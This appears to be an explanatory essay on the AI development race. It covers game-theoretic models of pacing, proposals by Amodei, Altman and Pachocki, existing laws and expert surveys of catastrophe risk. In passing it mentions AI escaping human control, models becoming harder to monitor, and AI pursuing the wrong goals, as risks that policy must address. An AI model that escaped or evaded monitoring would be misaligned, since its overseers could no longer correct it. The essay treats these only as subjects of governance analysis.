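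Amodei has tried to make this kind of pressure part of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls it a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods for others to adopt.

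In September 2026, OpenAI publicly copied a safety commitment from Anthropic. Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. Within days, Sam Altman said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman may have been thinking more of politicians and the press than of recruits, but no law required him to match Anthropic's commitment.

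Most of the other evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in people believing it. Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, but he sees the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

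Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more specific objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top on safety, and that this induces its rivals to join both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the companies that lose them a false impression of how much the practice matters.

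Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. For instance, he told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months. He also says that a company that is not in the lead can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on leading. Neither has measured how much influence a company would lose by coming second, so it is hard to say whether leading is worth speeding up the field.

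The race to the top is most convincing for practices that would hurt a rival much less than losing good engineers. Letting in evaluators is probably one of these. Slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice, and Amodei now wants legislation to govern the pace of AI. Still, the easier practice can help with the harder one. If evaluators let rivals see how fast each is moving, a company that slows down has less reason to fear that others are secretly speeding up.

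### What customers pay for

Customers might reward safety directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider selling model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training before they all compete for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays the penalty, and the provider pays nothing directly.

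Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from a small cut in its own costs as it would if all five made the same cut. Competition can therefore increase safety, the opposite of its effect in most models of the race. But stronger competition also reduces profits, which gives the firms less reason to invest, and in some cases total spending on safety falls.

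The provider may spend too little on safety training, because it benefits from a safer model only by charging higher fees, and the bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. The agencies together would be willing to pay for more safety training, but each negotiates its fee separately.

This weakens the hope that the market will restrain frontier developers, because those developers are the providers. Tsoy also considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. Travellers can switch providers when they notice bad advice, but customers cannot punish a company for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

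Market reward seems the weakest of these mechanisms for the largest risks, though it may work well for chatbots that give bad advice. Customers could learn from expert agreement about a danger that they cannot see for themselves, and a bank that believed the experts could refuse to buy from a careless developer. But the bank would mainly want to protect itself and would have little reason to pay for everyone else's protection.

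### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Grace's games, as in Gan's model, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can change pace at any time and see at least some of what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that can do both, but are interested only in profit, could keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

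Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than a racing firm's capability. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk either stays constant or grows with the gap between them.

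A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α when it races, and shrink with its rival's capability, at rate β when the rival races. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance at the same rate as the threshold. If they are already slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to stop and wait for the follower.

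The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen while the frontier is above the threshold. If the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into one equivalent figure.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
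- If it is above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race rather than pace. If the hazard is smaller than this, the two are better off racing even as a pair. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. It is higher because a firm that slows down in that position gives up all the growth from its own extra speed, while its rival's progress continues to hurt it.

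As an invented example, suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 30% a year and a racing rival lowers them by 20%. If safety advances at half the racing speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 15% a year. If it advances at three-quarters the racing speed, they fall to 2.5% and 7.5%.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Safety at half of racing speed | Safety at three-quarters of racing speed |
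|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Racing only | Racing only |
| 4% a year | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| 10% a year | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| 20% a year | Pacing only | Pacing only |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety favours pacing because a firm then has less to gain by outrunning the threshold. In Gan's model, better safety research makes developers speed up. The models therefore differ on whether funding safety research would slow the race or speed it up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms pace more readily when they give more weight to the future, provided that the hazard grows as a firm moves further past the threshold.

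When both equilibria exist, a firm cannot get the better one simply by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader has a small lead and the frontier is exactly at the safety threshold. The leader slows to the threshold's pace and the follower catches up. If the follower then keeps to that pace too, both firms are safe permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

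Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race permanently if either one starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, where the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever mutual pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as mutual racing. A firm that starts racing gains no lasting lead, because its rival sees this immediately and races too.

The pacing strategy also has to start in time. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, a pause long enough for safety to catch up means a long period of risk and lost growth, and the firms race instead. Late expert agreement may therefore no longer change what the firms want to do.

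### When rivals hide their progress

Fudenberg and Koh also account for the time companies keep new models in-house before releasing them. In their model, each firm's progress is invisible and has no effect on profit or risk until a fixed lag has passed. A firm can therefore race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible with or without secrecy. Above the upper cutoff, it is possible at any lag. Between the two, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With any lag, mutual racing can also be an equilibrium at every level of risk, although Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for this result.

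Pacing can survive a much longer lag when the danger is greater. With the invented figures, safety at half of racing speed, and firms that discount future profits at 20% a year, it survives a lag of up to about four months when the hazard is 5.5% a year, about eight months at 6%, and about four years at 10%. Firms that think the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing therefore need to see each other's work almost as it happens, while more worried firms can tolerate a good deal of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

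### What rivals have to believe about the danger and each other

Both firms in the model know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. Real developers have only estimates, so their choices depend on how dangerous they believe AI to be. If new research raised both firms' estimate from 4% to 10% a year, pacing would become possible in the middle column of the table. An increase from 10% to 20% would remove racing as an equilibrium, at least while each firm could see the other's progress. Scientific agreement would slow developers down only if scientists agreed that the danger is large. If they agreed on 2%, the firms would have good reason to race.

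Ethical agreement can have the same effect as a higher estimate of the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took account of the losses a disaster would cause to society. A firm that gave those losses only as much weight as its own lost profits, which is a very low weight to give to other people's lives, would behave as though the hazard were twice as high. If the true hazard were 4%, the firm would treat it as 8%, which is high enough to make pacing possible.

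The firms also need to trust each other to act on what they believe. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that want to stop if their rival stops, but suspect that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. News of a stop also takes time to arrive, and stopping is permanent. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

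Faster news about a rival does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of trust, more transparency can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and still more transparency can restore it.

Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms have the same estimate of the hazard, but their cutoffs also indicate roughly what happens when only one firm is worried. Suppose safety advances at half the racing speed, and one firm believes the hazard is 10% a year while its rival believes it is 2%. The rival races whatever the worried firm does. The worried firm then does best to race too, because 10% is below the upper cutoff of 15%. If its estimate were 20%, it would do better to hold back for a while when in the lead,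 but the unconvinced rival would soon overtake it and push the frontier past the safety threshold alone.

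## The view that agreement works only through enforceable rules

A law can bind a developer that doubts the danger, while persuasion and a rival's good example often cannot. People who take this view want experts to agree mainly because agreement helps pass such a law. Without a law, they argue, a careful developer depends on its rivals' goodwill.

Joe Benton, who left one of Anthropic's safety teams in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are trapped in a race, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. That autumn Anthropic postponed training its next model, while Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

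### What a penalty does to the race

The earlier example, in which each of two developers values winning safely at 100 and a rival's safe win at 40, shows how large a regulator's fine for going fast has to be. A developer gains 6.6 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 8.7 if its rival also goes fast. A fine between those two figures turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the developers still need to trust each other. With a fine above 8.7, being careful is best whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other or change its values.

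A larger fine also stops a developer that thinks there is no danger. Such a developer expects to gain 24 by going fast, whatever its rival does, so the fine must be above 24. This is the strongest argument for rules, because one unconvinced developer can undo everyone else's restraint.

The fines would have to be enormous, though. If the 60 points between winning and losing stand for $600 billion, which is not absurd for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, a fine of 8.7 points is $87 billion. If the regulator catches only half of the developers that cheat, the fine has to double. The power to stop a model's training or release is more practical, since a developer that cut safety to win would then have nothing to sell, but the regulator has to find out about the cuts in time.

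### Why lawmakers need agreement first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had not asked for such powers earlier. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day escape human control or help someone make biological weapons, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, partly so that lawmakers would have evidence for stricter rules later.

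By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

On this view, lawmakers need scientific agreement to write and defend rules. A law has to specify the risks, the tests and the results that count as failure, and if experts dispute all of these, a company that dislikes the law can always find an expert to testify against it. Lawmakers also need ethical agreement, because tests can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

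The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Amodei himself says Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could change beyond recognition in that time. In September he added that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

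The evaluators are there so that the other promises can be checked. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether a developer's training and safeguards match its public claims. They would also report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the developer trains them.

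A company that volunteers for inspection can choose what the inspectors see, which is why people might want a law. Anthropic's first experience with evaluators is an example. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The assessment produced an important estimate, that AI research at Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 30% faster to three times as fast. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR's public report also had to leave out Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know both.

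In his November essay, Amodei moved from steps to an outline for legislation. Its five principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail.

- Risk assessment: a developer would assess the risks when it begins training a new frontier model and when it first uses the model internally, as well as before general release. It would publish serious incidents.
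- Testing and auditing: a government agency or a licensed third party would test the model. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could stop its release, its internal use or its training.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- A waiting period: a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
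- Pacing: a model that reached a given level of capability would need safety and security to match, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei likens it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helped build another. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work, and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

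If each generation has to wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however good the models become. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14 days allow 26. When people still do most of the work and a new generation takes many months, the wait changes little, especially as the developer can keep using its older models. If AI systems could design a successor in a week, the wait would be almost the only limit on the pace of development.

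However, it would not limit how much better each generation is. A developer might also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as a new generation. The fifth principle would partly cover both problems if someone can measure capability well enough to say when a model has reached a new level.

Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that followed every rule would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees on both points. He calls liability a vital tool but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone, because it does not give companies the right incentives. A court can order a company to pay for a data breach, but nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

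### A limit that rises with understanding

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's November essay. It argues for limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

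The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing, since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Altman and Brockman, like Amodei, say that companies fall behind when they are cautious. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other companies kept to comparable standards. Under shared standards, a company would no longer fall behind for being careful.

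Their essay gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. An agreement without penalties could work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would probably fail soon after one developer found it inconvenient.

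### Perplexity as a common measure

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published about a week before Altman and Brockman's essay. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Language models first learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called pretraining.

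For each token in the test text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and the perplexity itself is *e* to the power of *L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower is better.

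Pachocki published values for several of OpenAI's models, and Microsoft then published one of its own, measured on OpenAI's test text with OpenAI's permission. The last column converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
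| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that major abilities have appeared along the way. Models became good at reasoning step by step around GPT-4's level, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a certain value until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

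Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity measures pretraining and misses most of what developers do afterwards, including the training that teaches a model to reason at length. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into the stages that perplexity does not measure.

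Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both companies use the same tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced Microsoft's figure, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead. This would remove the problem of different tokens, but companies would still need a shared test text. OpenAI took its figures from its internal code, so most outsiders cannot check them.

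No one can calculate where the limit should be, either. No theory links a model's perplexity to how dangerous it is, and Pachocki admits that he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The lowest achievable perplexity is also unknown, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability. Even so, perplexity seems a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because it also reflects gains from using computing power more efficiently. It would work best alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, as Pachocki and Altman both propose.

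Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or name a better measure. He suggested it might have to wait, because American securities law restricts what a company can say just after selling shares to the public. An essay by a chief executive does not commit the company to anything, and Anthropic's share prospectus says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

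### The rules that already exist

The closest thing the United States has to a national agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

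Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary. Congress has not made it law, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it or block that company's next model. The auditors could still make a difference by telling rivals and the public what a company is doing. Altman has suggested using the Accord's work on standards to discuss perplexity, which would bring the Accord closer to the subject of speed.

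California, New York and Illinois have binding transparency laws, which Amodei says Anthropic supported. California's law, as signed in 2025, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That may be enough to make a company file its reports, but it is trivial compared with the value of winning the AI race.

The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can ask it to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. But the Act does not set a common pace of development for companies to follow.

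| Rules | Source of authority | Limit on pace | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed federal law | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Authorities can stop training, use or release |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Proposed agreement between developers | Moving cap on capability | None specified |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | None | No legal penalty |
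| State laws | State law | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California |
| EU AI Act | EU law | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and possible withdrawal from sale |

No rule now in force sets a common limit on how fast developers may advance AI, so nobody has yet tested this view's main claim on them. Existing law can make a developer more open and perhaps more careful before it sells a model. It does little for a developer that wants to slow down but fears that others will not.

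### Permission to cooperate

Developers that agreed among themselves on a common pace might break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Two companies that agree to delay better products look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons, and their customers wait longer and may pay more.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. A court might be more lenient towards a safety standard than a ban on price competition, but a developer's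 lawyers could not guarantee that.

Alaga and Schuett faced this problem in *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. Alaga and Schuett considered versions ranging from voluntary to legally required pauses, and singled out antitrust law as an obstacle to overcome.

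In his September plan, Amodei asks the US government to consider waivers that would let AI companies coordinate on safety. A waiver would have to be narrow, or companies could use it to keep prices high. A law that imposed the same pace on every company would not need a waiver, because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in September that companies could start giving the public confidence in their safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. As an example, he said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

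Altman is right about measures a company can take alone, such as publishing its perplexity or giving evaluators access. The common limits OpenAI proposed two months later are harder, because rivals would have to promise one another not to build a better product yet. His argument therefore supports starting with openness now, but the slowdown itself still needs government help.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

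The companies proposing these rules are also the ones that would have to follow them. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and then keep newcomers out. OpenAI's measure already illustrates this worry, because a rival needs OpenAI's permission to use its test text.

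Amodei's principles would exempt most start-ups, which are nowhere near the frontier. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would bear the full cost, but it would already be spending huge sums on computing power. The waiting period might even help it, because the wait would apply when a model is much more capable than those before it. That would probably slow the leader most and give others time to catch up, so the waiting period is unlikely to be a trick to protect Anthropic's position. An incumbent could more easily abuse the choice of tests by lobbying for ones its own models pass.

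Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. He also thinks that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that letting a handful of companies race unrestrained is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. His doubts are a reason for legislators to write the rules with independent advice, and they are a stronger objection to OpenAI's agreement between companies than to a law.

Regulators could also misuse their power. Le Pogam says that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. This overlooks some of Amodei's proposals. In June he proposed limiting the blocking power to four named risks, called for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and suggested that licensed private organisations could do the testing. He has not explained in detail how these safeguards would work against a determined government. Officials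 with narrower powers can also do less harm but may be unable to act on an unforeseen danger.

Other critics think the rules are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If they can't build it safely, a waiting period only postpones the disaster, unless regulators use the time to discover this and then block further development.

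### Rules that stop at the border

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The two governments gave opposite reasons, but neither response suggests much interest in a common pace.

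Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China down in other ways. He supports stricter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of American models. He puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

If Chinese developers kept up their pace, each 90-day wait would shorten the leading American developer's lead by at most three months, and two to four waits could eliminate it. The actual loss should be smaller, because research would continue during the wait and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Export controls might lengthen the lead, though China could respond by investing more in its own chips. A domestic law could therefore remove much of the competitive pressure among American companies and allow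 a year or so of slower progress without China's cooperation. To slow down for much longer, the United States would have to accept losing its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

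## How far experts agree about the danger

All three views assume that experts agree about the dangers of AI, or at least that they could. Most agree that AI might cause a catastrophe. They disagree much more about how likely one is and how soon it could come. In joint statements, they tend to leave open whether developers should slow down now.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the latest, from December 2024, 1,489 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and their mean 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The results came out in September 2026, but the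 researchers had answered long before that summer's incidents.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey from the same month in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. At least three-quarters put it at 1% or higher, which would be alarming for any other technology, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything. But the disagreement still matters, because a 25% risk can justify much larger sacrifices than a 1% risk.

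Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about a quarter of all researchers instead of half. A bias that large seems unlikely, because AI Impacts presented the survey as being about progress in AI, but a smaller one is quite possible.

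Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across versions of the question. Even among researchers who expected more harm than good, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

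Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the extinction question. The models probably echo the expert polls in their training data, so their answers do not independently confirm the human ones.

People who have worked at the leading companies often give higher figures than the wider field. Evan Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within ten years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk"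 of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. Averaging these estimates would not make sense, because they cover different events and periods. Williams also assumes that nobody intervenes, while other forecasters may give a low figure because they expect governments to step in.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some clearly do, but it is hard to say how many. Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety researchers are overrepresented among them.

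### Twenty-four risks compared

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

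The experts considered 24 risks and, for each one they knew about, estimated the harm up to late 2030. They did so by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy. They made each estimate twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

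| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing for advantage and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The experts ranked it among the top five risks by average severity, almost level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They also thought pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, a larger proportional reduction than for any other risk in the table.

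Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a treaty while another imagined better testing. They also did not ask which precautions would work, which means a developer cannot use the 7% figure to choose between them.

These percentages are not comparable with the 10% from the AI Impacts survey, because a $100 billion loss is about what a very destructive hurricane costs and is far less severe than human extinction. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated the probability of much worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths, at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts specialise in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts. In previous research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions)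 did.

Even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing the wrong goals. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to name three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. More discussion may therefore do little to settle how great the danger is until there is more evidence.

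They agreed much more about responsibility. For nearly all the risks, the median expert held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for addressing the danger, and governments and regulators similarly responsible. For most of the risks, the ratings for developers met a strict test of consensus, with at least 90% of experts within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% exactly on it. This is some of the best evidence of ethical agreement about AI. However, "responsibility" combined what developers ought to do with what they can do and how far they cause the harm, so an expert could hold a developer primarily responsible without thinking it should give up its lead.

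### How soon advanced AI might arrive

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound almost the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, meaning an AI system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

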